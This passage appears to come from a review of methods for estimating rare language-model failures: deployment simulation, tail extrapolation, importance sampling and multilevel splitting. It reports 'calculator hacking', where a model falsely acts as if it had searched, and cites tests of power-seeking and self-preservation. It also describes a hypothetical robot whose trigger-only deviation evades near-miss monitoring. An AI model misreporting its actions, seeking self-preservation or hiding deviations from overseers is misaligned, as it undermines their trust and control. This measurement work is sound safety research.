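The most direct method is to count deviations. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took users' conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000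 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the previous model worked about as well as the simulation, but the simulation was usually better where rates had changed substantially.

Counting failures in a sample can miss very rare ones. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. They also warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

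Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the test set instead. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, even if it is tiny. The highest probability they expect among n queries follows a simple pattern:

−log(−log p) = c + d log n

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest values in a small test set, then extend the line to a larger n. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, about a third of the forecasts were underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error. The method also worked on multiple-choice tests of power-seeking and self-preservation. But it assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and they didn't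 test what happens when users' requests change.

Other methods make the rare behaviour more common, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's top answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 50 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as one fiftieth. This matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate probabilities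 of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding at least one harmful answer in 500 tries.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) similarly concentrates on failure-prone questions. For models that make errors on 0.1% to 0.01% of questions, its estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the error rate. Uniform sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions for the same precision.

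Another technique, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a model's response runs to at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). They generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 that led to the longest responses, and varied those to get a new set of 1,000. Each round multiplies the probability by one tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a third of the prompts reached 20,000 tokens after three rounds, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The researchers compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

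Their estimates depended heavily on the prompts. One Nemotron model produced very long responses to 54.5% of prompts from one generator and 0.93% from another. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the situations it meets. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly argues that failure rates differ between users because their mixes of tasks differ. A robot that is safe on a quiet ward might deviate more often on a children's ward.

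Much rarer events are even harder to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The tests used tiny language models with one to four layers, for which earlier researchers had established the true rates with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Even with that many inputs, a one-in-a-billion event would have happened only about four times. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events. The paper's own version of multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one event to another. The paper suggests that auditors looking for catastrophic risks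 might prefer the method that overestimates. An overseer should not treat an estimate of zero as proof that a deviation can't happen.

Multilevel splitting could also work for a simulated robot. Suppose the robot comes within a metre of someone on 1% of trips, within 20 cm on 1% of those, and makes contact on 1% of those. The probability of contact is then one in a million per trip, and an overseer could estimate it from thousands of simulated trips instead of millions. But the method only works if near misses lead up to the rare event. A robot that deviates only when it sees a red trolley may keep a normal distance on every other trip, so there would be no near misses to follow. The overseer would have to think of putting a red trolley in the simulation.
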